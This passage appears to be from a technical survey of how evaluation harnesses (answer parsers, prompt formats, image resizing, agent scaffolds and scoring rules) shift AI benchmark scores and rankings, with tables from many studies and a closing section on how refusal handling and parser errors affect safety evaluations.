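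Many questions remain hard for models whatever the image size. Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, at six or seven image sizes. For about 31% of pairings of a question with a model series, average accuracy stayed below 20% across all the model and image sizes tested. These errors limit how much a better image setting can raise a score.

### Two tests that found little effect

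For *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) turned text benchmarks into images of printed pages. Before choosing a resolution, they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash at several resolutions between 72 and 300 pixels per inch, and its scores hardly changed.

The eye exam suggests why resolution made no difference in ReadBench. ReadBench uses 12-point Arial, whose capital letters are between 8 and 9 pixels tall at 72 pixels per inch. In the eye exam, newer Gemini models could read letters of 4 or 5 pixels when the image was small enough to avoid being shrunk. If Gemini 2.0 Flash was roughly as good, it could easily read the text at even the lowest resolution ReadBench tested, and extra pixels would not have helped. The result is therefore credible for ordinary printed pages, but it doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that lower resolution has no effect on models. ReadBench tested only one model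 at different resolutions, and never made the letters small enough to find where reading fails.

The other result comes from *VisTW* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in Traditional Chinese. Its multiple-choice part consists of exam questions with pictures such as X-rays, maps and circuit diagrams. Accuracy on these questions stayed about the same from one eighth of the original size to four times that size. The other part has open questions about everyday photos of things like menus and rail maps. Scores on these rose with image size up to about half the original size, then levelled off.

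Exam diagrams often have large, simple shapes that remain clear in a small image. But in the resolution test, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored only 33% on the multiple-choice part at normal size. Guessing would earn about 25%, so its score could not drop much when the images were shrunk. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which scored 50%, provides better evidence that these questions need little detail.

### Enlarging an image can change the answer

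Harnesses sometimes enlarge images. VLMEvalKit, for example, sets a minimum image size for Qwen-VL models, so it enlarges an 800 by 600 pixel chart to about 1.4 times its original width and height. This adds no information, so ideally the model's answers would stay the same.

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested this on ten open models with 1,000 questions from five benchmarks. They either enlarged the images by 1.5 to 6 times or kept them at their original size and added white space around them. For three of the models, the table shows the average share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

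| Model | Enlarged | White space on all sides | White space along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.1% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 86.6% | 84.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 89.0% | 70.7% | 52.1% |

Pixtral handled enlarged images well but lost almost half its correct answers when white space made the image very long or very wide. Qwen3-VL-8B was instead weak on enlarged images. Padding along one dimension usually did more harm than padding on all sides, even though it adds fewer tokens. Schild and de Melo conclude that unusual proportions disrupt how models encode position, and that this matters more than the number of empty tokens.

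These figures exaggerate the effect on a benchmark score because they leave out answers that changed from wrong to right. Averaged over all the alterations, 8.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed from right to wrong and 6.7% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 points. For Pixtral, the figures were 17.1% and 8.3%, a net loss of about 9 points. Some of the answers that changed were probably guesses. Enlarging images by 1.5 times, the setting closest to VLMEvalKit's treatment of the chart, raised several models' accuracy and lowered that of others. A minimum image size may therefore favour some models over others.

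### More tokens can't restore lost detail

A file can have many pixels but little detail, for instance if a harness has shrunk a photo and then enlarged it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues shrank the V\*Bench photos to 224 pixels on the long side and then scaled them back to their original size. InternVL3.5-8B received the same number of tokens as with the untouched photos, but raising the tile limit from 1 to 36 added only 6.8 points, compared with 30.4 for the untouched photos.

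Li and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen2.5-VL. Adding blank borders to 224-pixel images changed its accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Doubling the images' size with software that generates plausible detail raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%, well below the 53.2% the model reached with real 448-pixel images.

The order of the steps also matters, especially in tests of how models handle poor images. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot, and tested whether adding blur or noise makes models more likely to answer "parrot". It estimated a weight for how strongly the image's clarity affects the model's choice, with zero meaning no effect.

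Three of the tested models shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels. The weights for these models were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01 when the researchers degraded the full-size picture, but 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when they resized the picture before degrading it. In the first version of the test, shrinking had removed most of the blur. A blur that spreads each point over 10 pixels in a picture 3,360 pixels wide spreads it over only one pixel once the picture is 336 wide. Researchers who added blur only at full size could easily have concluded that these models cope well with poor images, when the models had barely received any blur.

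### Choosing frames from a video

With video, the harness or the model's processor also has to choose which frames to keep. Suppose it takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, which puts them almost 19 seconds apart. An event that lasts five seconds has only about a 27% chance of appearing in any of them, so a question about that event tests the frame sampling more than the model.

More frames would help, but with a fixed token budget, each frame would have to be smaller. With a budget of 8,192 visual tokens, 32 frames get 256 tokens each and 128 frames get 64. Using 32 larger frames is better for reading a sign that stays in view, and using 128 smaller ones is better for noticing a brief event. The resizing experiments described above all used still images, so they don't show how much such a change would affect the score on a video benchmark.

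## Does the problem fade as models get stronger?

There is a good argument that the problem should fade as models get stronger. Strong models usually answer in the requested format, so the parser can read nearly all their replies and the fallback has little effect on their scores. Harness effects would then matter mainly for small open models.

But this argument applies only to the fallback. A parser can still extract the wrong letter from a reply that follows the instructions, which is how one reasoning model's MMAD score moved by 9.5 points. The prompt and the image size also affect which answer a model gives, even when it formats the answer correctly.

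Each unreadable reply also costs a strong model more, because it is more likely to contain the right answer. If the scorer marks all unreadable replies wrong, then

$$\text{points lost} = c \times a,$$

where $c$ is the non-compliance rate and $a$ is the share of unreadable replies that contain the right answer. A weak model with $c = 20\%$ and $a = 30\%$ loses 6 points. A strong model with $c = 8\%$ and $a = 90\%$ loses 7.2, even though it breaks the format less than half as often.

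### Prompt formats and model size

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* directly tests the effect of model size by running two models from each of three families on V\*Bench, using 48 prompt formats that differ only in option labels and punctuation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
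| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.44 | 72.65 | 81.71 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.52 | 78.85 | 81.54 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.41 | 32.31 | 36.25 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.09 | 41.78 | 47.65 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 59.70 | 57.21 | 61.41 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 70.05 | 67.61 | 71.81 | 4.2 |

(The paper's text gives a range of 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its lowest and highest scores are 9.1 points apart.)

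The larger model's scores varied less in the Qwen family and more in the Gemma family, and size made no difference for GPT-5.2. The Gemma result is weak evidence that larger models are more sensitive, because Gemma-3-4B averaged 34%, not far above guessing on four-option questions, so its score had little room to fall. The Qwen result is better evidence that size can help, but the 7B model still scored higher than the 32B model in 7 of the 48 formats.

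Part of the effect comes from the tokenizer, the code that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers merge an option letter with the bracket before it, so "(A)" becomes "(A" and ")", and the letter is never a separate token. A larger model with the same tokenizer would have the same problem. The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3's always keeps the letter separate and the 27B model's score still changed by 5.9 points.

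These ranges span the lowest to the highest of 48 scores, so two formats picked at random would usually differ by less. A range of 4.2 points corresponds to about eight of V\*Bench's 191 questions. The experiment also doesn't cover the strongest models, since nano and mini are small versions of GPT-5.2.

### What a strong model can lose to formatting

A text-only test shows that a leading model can still lose many points because of formatting. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where secondary school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. Most problems require a list of answers. The scoring code compared each list with the reference line by line, so one missing line could cause all the later answers to be marked wrong. The score, out of 100, combines exact matches with a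 measure of partial matches.

The researchers then rescored the replies with a light parser that removes item labels and similar clutter. They had developed it on Linguini, an older set of olympiad problems.

| Model | IOL 2026, before | IOL 2026, after | Linguini, before | Linguini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 19.4 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | 26.0 | 50.8 |
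| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 51.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 19.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3 | 23.2 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the new problems, gained 14.1 points there. GLM-4.7-Flash's replies had the expected line format on only 2 of the 14 tasks, but it gained nothing because it had almost no right answers to recover. GLM-5.2 gained as much as Opus, so the gain doesn't simply grow with a model's strength.

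A model could use the expected line format on nearly every task and still lose many points without parsing. Before parsing, Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol both used that format on 13 of 14 tasks, but parsing raised Opus's score by 14 points and left GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged. Opus's exact-match score rose by 15.3 points. Each task is worth about 7 points, so the parser must have recovered answers on at least two tasks, including at least one where the line format was already correct.

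The original scoring code, rather than the models, may have caused some of these format errors. The prompt allowed either one answer per line or a JSON list. The parser had to repair, among other things, JSON lists written on a single line, so the original code apparently rejected a layout that the prompt allowed.

Parsing also moved Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and into the top two commercial models, which Sánchez and colleagues sent to the olympiad's jury. The jury gave Opus 79.5 points, enough for gold, and Gemini 60.5, enough for silver. Both marks are closer to the scores after parsing than to those before, although the jury also marked explanations, which the code did not score. Sol might have done just as well as Gemini. It averaged 55.8 without the parser over three other runs, so a gap of four points on 14 tasks could easily be noise.

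### Unexplained scores on the OmniEvaluator leaderboard

Some stronger models' scores come out in an implausible order on the leaderboard that Lee and colleagues built with OmniEvaluator, which suggests that stronger models are not immune to harness problems. Two of the benchmarks in the table, MMBench and AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, are multiple-choice. The other two require short answers and are scored with ANLS.

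| Model | AI2D | MMBench | DocVQA | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.2 | 82.3 | 78.2 | 35.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.7 | 84.6 | 61.4 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.7 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.2 | 13.3 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 79.1 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 57.7 |

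Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.6 on DocVQA, about half the score of an open model with 3 billion parameters. The ranking of the three Claude models on the two short-answer benchmarks is the reverse of their ranking on the multiple-choice ones. This could happen if the larger Claude models wrote longer replies, which ANLS penalises. Differences in how each model received the images could also have contributed. The paper includes no sample replies from Claude and gives no cause.

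Gemini 3.1 Pro scored low on all four benchmarks, and worse than guessing on AI2D and MMBench. Its connection to OmniEvaluator worked at least some of the time, because it scored 98.8% on MATH, a text benchmark. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, it scored only 50.1%, while an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 69.1%.

The paper's fuller results table leaves out Opus's DocVQA score and all image results for Gemini 3.1 Pro without explanation. Lee and colleagues rerun a few "anchor" models after each software update to catch errors, but all the anchors in that table are open models. An error that affects only commercial models could therefore go unnoticed.

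Reading a few dozen of the saved replies would probably reveal the cause. Without that check, this table is not enough to conclude that a 3B model reads documents better than Opus.

### Agents get tools and memory from the harness

In the evaluations discussed so far, the model answered each question once. An agent works in many steps, and its harness controls which tools it can use, what it remembers and what happens after an error. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven agent harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on office and software tasks that end in a set of files. The same code checked the files from every harness, giving partial credit for each completed part and a zero for breaking a safety rule.

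Seven models also attempted 26 multimodal tasks with each harness:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5 (Goose) | 68.8 (Codex) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.3 (OpenClaw) | 70.5 (Codex) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.5 (OpenCode) | 64.4 (Nanobot) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.9 (Claude Code) | 76.7 (OpenClaw) |
| Kimi-K3 | 28.1 (Codex) | 72.7 (OpenClaw) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.8 (Codex) | 45.1 (Claude Code) |
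| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.6 (Nanobot) | 69.0 (Claude Code) |

Kimi-K3's scores differ by almost 45 points. It completed 8 of the 26 tasks in full with OpenClaw and none with Codex. The cause is unknown, but it wasn't inactivity, since Kimi-K3 made about 36 requests per task in Codex. A language model was used to classify the errors in 12 of the Codex runs, but seven of them lacked enough evidence.

GPT-5.6 Terra did best with Codex and worst with OpenClaw, while Kimi did best with OpenClaw and worst with Codex, so Codex isn't simply a bad harness. Each model ran only once per task with each harness, and each task is worth almost 4 points, so chance accounts for some of these differences, though probably not all of Kimi's.

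The same study has some evidence that stronger models depend less on the harness. On 274 tasks without images, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score varied only from 66.5 to 73.1 across harnesses, while Qwen3.8-27B's varied from 25.9 to 65.1. Across ten models, those with higher mean scores generally had a smaller spread of scores across harnesses (rank correlation −0.76).

This correlation probably overstates how much a model's strength steadies its scores across harnesses. A model that fails badly in one harness gets both a lower mean and a larger spread, so the two measures would be linked even if strength had no effect. The correlation weakens to about −0.55 when models are ranked by their score in their best harness instead of their mean. When only fully completed tasks counted, stronger models were no steadier than weaker ones, and the share of tasks that Sol completed varied from 23% to 32%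 across harnesses.

### Why this is different from a parsing error

When a parser misses the word "Turku" in a finished reply, the model has already done its work, and a better parser can recover the answer. An agent harness acts before every step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe this as a loop. Slightly simplified, it is

$$a_t \sim M\big(c(s_t)\big), \qquad s_{t+1} = C(s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

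At step $t$, the harness shows the model $M$ part of the current state, $c(s_t)$. The model chooses an action $a_t$, the environment returns a result $o_t$, and the harness uses $C$ to compute the next state. A change to $c$ or $C$ at the second step can alter every later action, so researchers can't rescore a saved run to find out what would have happened with a different harness.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B did very badly in the Goose harness, which has no tool for reading text files. Across 261 runs, Qwen made 69 requests for tools that Goose didn't have, and all but one were attempts to read a file. Other models read files through the command line instead. In some of these runs, Qwen never produced the required files, so a better scorer would not have given it any more credit.

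In another case, Qwen's conversation grew too long for the model during a multimodal task. Nanobot resent nearly the same request, which was rejected again. Goose had Qwen summarise its work, which cut the input from about 64,000 tokens to 8,400 and allowed the run to continue.

Kimi's scores of 28.1 and 72.7 can both be correct, because they measure two different systems. A company that plans to use Kimi with OpenClaw needs the second score. Zhang and colleagues accept that the harness is part of any agent in use, but argue that models can't be compared by their scores unless the harness is disclosed. They cite xAI's Grok 4, which solved 58.6% of the software bugs in a benchmark with a public harness and between 72% and 75% with xAI's own. A reader who sees only the higher figure could credit the model with a gain that came from the harness.

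They also reject the idea that better models will make the problem disappear. In their own test on 100 coding tasks, three leading models gained 8.5 to 13.0 points when they replaced a minimal harness with one that compressed the context, retried failed steps and checked the results. This shows that good models still benefit from a good harness. But they chose the three models for their similar ability, so the test can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

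### Robot models

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, combine both kinds of problem. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, tried to reproduce published results for six of these models in simulated environments. Several settings that seemed minor had large effects:

- X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 42% when the harness took the robot's own position data from the wrong source.
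- OpenVLA-OFT fell from 95% to 56% on long tasks because the harness used a different convention for describing rotations.
- GR00T fell from between 30% and 55% to zero without data on the position of the robot's hand, which only an internal version of the simulator supplied.
- OpenVLA lost about 3 points when the harness left out an image crop that the model's paper doesn't mention.

Some models output a target position and others output a change in position, and confusing the two also produced a success rate of zero. Both are lists of seven numbers, so the harness can't distinguish them from the data alone.

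These are mistakes, like parsing errors, because each model has settings that its developers intended. With the right settings, Choi and colleagues reproduced all six models' results on LIBERO, the one benchmark they all shared, to within about two points. A saved run can't be used to correct such a mistake, because once the arm has moved to the wrong place, the camera shows a different scene and the model responds to that. The whole test has to run again. Strong models can also be affected. X-VLA was among the best of the six and lost more than 55 points because of one wrong setting.

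## Are harness effects larger than the differences between models?

Changing the harness can shift a model's score by more than the gap between it and the model with the closest score. It changes the ranking of the models much less often, because a harness that lowers one model's score often lowers other models' scores too.

Let $S_{m,h}$ be the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. Switching to another harness $h'$ can change:

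- the score of one model, by $S_{m,h'} - S_{m,h}$
- the gap between two models $a$ and $b$, which is $G_h = S_{a,h} - S_{b,h}$
- the order of the two models, which reverses if $G_h$ changes sign

A model's score can change a lot without much change in the gap between models. The table shows Hasan and Lwowski's results for three models on MMAD, the benchmark of industrial parts. Both columns are based on the same model replies.

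| Model | Closest-option rule | Abstaining rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 74.1 | 52.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 65.6 | 44.4 |

Llama and Pixtral both lose more than 21 points under the abstaining rule, so Llama's lead over Pixtral hardly changes (8.5 points against 7.8). Qwen loses nothing, so its lead over Llama grows from 9.6 points to 31.5. The order of the three models stays the same, so a factory that wants the best one would choose Qwen under either rule. But a factory that wants to know whether Llama is nearly as good as Qwen would get very different answers depending on the rule.

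A shift that affects two models equally still distorts their comparison unless both were run on the same harness. If a reader takes Pixtral's 65.6 from one paper and Llama's 52.2 from another, Pixtral seems to be 13.4 points better. But Llama scores higher when the same rule is applied to both models, whichever of the two rules is used.

### Two models in four harness settings

Lee and colleagues ran two toolkits with two prompts, which allows the same comparison when the model's input also changes. The table gives the toolkits' own scores for the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni.

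| Benchmark | Model | lmms-eval, usual prompt | lmms-eval, vague prompt | VLMEvalKit, usual prompt | VLMEvalKit, vague prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 3B | 57.1 | 51.0 | 54.2 | 53.2 |
| MMStar | 7B | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| MMStar | Lead of the 7B | 5.6 | −3.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| RealWorldQA | 3B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 63.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 7B | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| RealWorldQA | Lead of the 7B | 4.6 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

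On RealWorldQA, the larger model leads by 4.6 to 7.1 points whatever the harness. Lee and colleagues explain that both toolkits' parsers accept both answer formats that the two prompts produce. On MMStar, the larger model leads in three settings but trails in the fourth, lmms-eval with the vague prompt.

The reversal was even larger when the verifier graded the same lmms-eval replies, so misread replies don't explain it. By the verifier's grading, the 7B model led by 6.3 points under the usual prompt and trailed by 5.7 under the vague one. Its score fell almost as far as it had in lmms-eval's scoring, so nearly all of the fall came from changes in its replies. The 3B model's score fell by 6.1 points in lmms-eval's scoring but by only 1.5 in the verifier's, so most of its loss was a grading problem. That problem partly obscured how far the 7B model had fallen behind.

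The vague instruction can't be the whole cause, because in VLMEvalKit it lowered the 7B model's score by only one point. The toolkits may lay out the question and options differently, or lmms-eval may have cut off long replies before the answer. The verifier would reject those replies too. The paper includes no sample replies for MMStar, so the cause remains unknown.

The gap between two models can also grow much larger without changing their order. On GQA, the vague prompt widened the 3B model's lead in VLMEvalKit from 0.3 to 28.4 points, although its lead in the verifier's scores was less than two points under both prompts.

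### How much of a gap could be chance?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked. A different sample would give a slightly different score even if the harness stayed the same. If a model's accuracy is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ independently chosen questions, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

MMStar has 1,500 questions. For the 7B model's score of 62.7%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.627 \times 0.373 / 1500} \approx 1.25$ points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 points either way.

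If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{G} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_a^2 + \mathrm{SE}_b^2}.$$

This gives about 1.8 points for the two Qwen models, so the 7B model's 5.6-point lead under lmms-eval's usual prompt is well beyond chance.

The true standard error is probably smaller, because both models answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right, the formula becomes $\sqrt{(d - G^2)/n}$, with $G$ and $d$ as fractions. For $d = 25\%$, the standard error of the gap would be 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues don't report $d$, so 1.8 points is the safer figure.

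The 3B model's lead of 3.1 points under the vague prompt is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the 8.7-point swing between the two prompts, from a 5.6-point lead for the 7B model to a 3.1-point lead for the 3B model. The standard error of that swing is about 2.6 points, even if all four scores are independent. Chance could easily explain the difference between the 7B model's leads under the toolkits' usual prompts, which are 5.6 points in one toolkit and 7.9 in the other.

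Adding questions reduces only the sampling error. If MMStar had 150,000 questions of the same kind, the standard error of a score would fall from about 1.25 points to 0.13. The vague prompt would still lower the 7B model's score in lmms-eval by roughly 15 points, because it would affect the replies to the new questions in the same way.

A harness effect of 3 points can be larger than the standard error even on quite small benchmarks. For a score near 50%, the standard error drops below 3 points at about 280 questions. Error bars based on the number of questions don't include the harness effect.

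### Splitting the variation into parts

A simple statistical model separates the sources of variation:

$$S_{m,h} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{m,h} + \varepsilon_{m,h}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how much better or worse than average model $m$ is, and $\beta_h$ is how generous harness $h$ is to all models. The interaction $\gamma_{m,h}$ is the extra gain or loss of this particular model in this particular harness, and $\varepsilon_{m,h}$ is sampling error. If these parts are independent of each other, their variances add up:

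$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{harness}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as the benchmark grows. For two models in the same harness, $\beta_h$ cancels out of the gap:

$$G_h = (\alpha_a - \alpha_b) + (\gamma_{a,h} - \gamma_{b,h}) + (\varepsilon_{a,h} - \varepsilon_{b,h}).$$

A harness can therefore be very strict without distorting a comparison, provided it is equally strict with both models. The models' order may change when the interaction is about as large as the true difference between them. If the two scores come from different harnesses, the gap between them also includes the difference in $\beta$.

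The table applies this to the MMStar and RealWorldQA scores and shows how the sum of squared deviations from the average splits up.

| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction and sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA, all four settings | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| MMStar, all four settings | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| MMStar, without lmms-eval's vague prompt | 89% | 9% | 2% |

On RealWorldQA, almost all the variation in scores comes from the difference between the models. On MMStar, the harness accounts for three times as much variation as the model. However, the model accounts for more if the comparison excludes one setting, a prompt that neither toolkit uses by default.

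Lee and colleagues report one score per cell, so the interaction can't be separated from sampling error. The shares also depend on which models are compared. If the 7B model had been compared with a much weaker model than the 3B one, the share due to model choice would have been larger in every row.

### When does the order change?

Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in rank when they replaced only the fallback. An abstaining rule put a different model first on MMMU, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.58$). They could have missed a real change on MMMU, because they seem to have used only 150 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points. They also report that replacing MMMU's random picks with their expected value changes the order of the models, so part of the official order depends on a random seed.

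Changing the parser had more effect. Letting ScienceQA's parser accept an option letter in brackets raised Llama's score by 29.5 points, but this moved it up only one place, from last to fourth of five models.

The choice of parser can also reverse the order of two models on MMAD. With the closest-option rule, the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores 4.3 points above Llama if the parser keeps the last option letter and 5.2 points below if it keeps the first. With an abstaining rule, Llama would trail under both parsers, so the reversal requires two questionable scoring choices, the closest-option rule and keeping the first letter.

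Ye and colleagues compared official scores on short-answer benchmarks with scores that also count answers the official scoring rejected but a judge model accepted. They point out that on three benchmarks, the average correction is larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring models. The table gives the figures in points for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Average correction | Largest minus smallest correction | Smallest gap between neighbours | Change in order |
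|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 | None |
| TextVQA | 4.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | One swap |
| DocVQA | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | One swap |

The gap between two models changes by the difference between their corrections. The average correction does not measure this change, because it is mostly a shift that all four models share. Across all six benchmarks, the 18 gaps between models ranked next to each other have a median of 3.7 points. The judge changed these gaps by a median of only 0.9 points, which explains why so few models changed places.

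Both swaps were between InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B. On TextVQA, Llama's lead of 1.3 points became a lead of 0.1 for InternVL. On DocVQA, InternVL's lead of 1.4 points became a lead of 0.2 for Llama. The new leads are too small to mean anything, so the judge effectively turned both leads into ties. InternVL's official lead on DocVQA disappeared even though it was nearly three standard errors wide, since the standard error of the gap is only about 0.5 points with 5,349 questions.

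Text-only benchmarks provide a more extreme test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) describes an evaluation of 15 open models on the English and Korean questions in BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks. The prompt asked models to put the final answer in a marked box. The scoring code for the Korean questions failed to extract an answer from 98.0% of Gemma-3-4B's replies and 66.8% of a small Olmo model's. After the researchers improved the extraction rules and re-scored everything, the failure rates fell to 1.1% and 14.8%. Even so, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.99.

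That correlation is Spearman's

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)},$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the number of places model $i$ moved. If one of 15 models climbs two places and pushes two others down by one, then $\rho \approx 0.99$. The statistic therefore says little about what happened to any single model, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining differences to Gemma's corrected rank. Gemma also had little room to climb. On the English questions without a cultural focus, where unreadable replies were much less common, it still beat only two of the other 14 models.

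The choice of questions changed the models' ranking much more. In English, 29.5% of model pairs switched order between the science questions and those on art and sports.

An extraction error that affects a good model can change the top of the ranking. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) had three text models label the sentiment of 100 passages, and graded the replies with and without code that extracts the label.

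| Model | Without extraction | With extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90 | 96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58 | 91 |

The leader changes from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-14B, but with 100 passages, neither lead is statistically significant. The change is much clearer for Llama-2-13B, whose gap behind Llama-3.1-8B shrinks from 35 points to two. This is the most important correction in the study, but a list of ranks would not show it because Llama-2-13B stays in last place.

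Resampling the data also shows how far to trust a ranking. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight language models by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt when asked several times. Sarkar then drew new sets of prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and ranked the models again each time. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the draws. The top two each kept their place in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The models had 3 to 22 prompts each, so larger benchmarks should give steadier rankings, but models with close scores will always be the first to swap places.

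Resampling cannot show the effect of analysis choices that stay the same in every resampled table, such as the rule for merging repeated measurements of a prompt. Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once, and using another equally defensible merging rule changed four of the eight rows and moved the study's headline figure by 7.1 points.

### Typical effects and headline effects

Papers on harnesses tend to lead with their largest number. Lee and colleagues report swings of up to 88 points, and Hasan and Lwowski's abstract cites "up to 22 points". The median across all results in each study is much smaller.

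| Change to the harness | Source | Comparisons | Median change in a score | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other toolkit, usual prompts | Lee and colleagues | 6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Vague prompt instead of the usual one | Lee and colleagues | 18 | 1.1 | 88.4 |
| Abstaining rule instead of the official fallback | Hasan and Lwowski | 40 | 1.2 | 30.3 |
| Judge's corrections added to string matching | Ye and colleagues | 24 | 2.9 | 10.8 |

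(The first row leaves out OCRBench, where the gap is probably a mistake in scale.)

The median gap between neighbouring models in Ye and colleagues' tests was 3.7 points. All four medians in the table are below that, so a typical harness change is smaller than a typical gap between neighbours. But 7 of the 18 gaps were under 1.5 points, and an ordinary harness change can decide which of two models that close scores higher. In three of the four rows, the largest change exceeds most of the gaps.

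These medians depend on what the researchers chose to test. Hasan and Lwowski tested only small open models, which probably raised the number of unreadable replies. They say the fallback usually changes scores by 1 to 5 points, except on MMAD and ScienceQA, and by 8 to 10 points for models that give rambling replies. Their 30.3-point figure comes from ScienceQA, which has an unusually strict parser.

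Changes to the input can also reorder models, but the clearest examples come from tests that varied the settings widely. Qwen2.5-VL rose from seventh of eight models to first as images grew from 112 pixels, a size few people would use in a benchmark, to 1,344 pixels. The 7B version beat the 32B version in 7 of 48 prompt formats.

The typical size of parser errors is the hardest to estimate. The known errors are large, such as the 29.5 points on ScienceQA and the 33 points for Llama-2-13B, but researchers usually report a parser error because it was big enough to notice. An error of two or three points would look like an ordinary difference between models, and someone would have to read the models' replies to find it.

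## What do scoring choices do to safety evaluations?

Safety evaluations use the same kinds of prompts, parsers and judge models as other benchmarks, but the consequences of a scoring error depend on what the test measures.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help someone cause serious harm, so a high score is a warning. If the evaluation software fails to count correct answers, the model looks safer than it is, and the error is easy to miss because the developer hoped for a low score.

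A harmful-compliance test measures how often a model helps with requests it should refuse. The model looks more dangerous than it is if the judge scoring its replies mistakes refusals for help, and safer than it is if the judge overlooks harmful replies.

The same fault can have opposite effects on tests of dangerous capabilities and tests of refusal. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds of test for Beam, a model with downloadable weights. If the model runs out of tokens before it answers a biology question, it gets no credit, so it looks less capable and therefore safer. If it runs out before it writes any reply to a request it should refuse, it also gets no credit, so it looks less safe.

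### A model that refuses 40% of the questions

Suppose a developer has 100 four-option questions about dangerous biology and treats a score of 50% as cause for alarm. A model refuses 40 of the questions and gets 42 of the other 60 right.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 42 / 100 | 42% | No |
| Pick a random option | (42 + 10) / 100 | 52% on average | Usually |
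| Exclude them | 42 / 60 | 70% | Yes |

If $r$ is the share of questions the model refuses, $a$ its accuracy on the rest and $k$ the number of options, the three scores are

$$a(1-r), \qquad a(1-r) + \frac{r}{k}, \qquad a.$$

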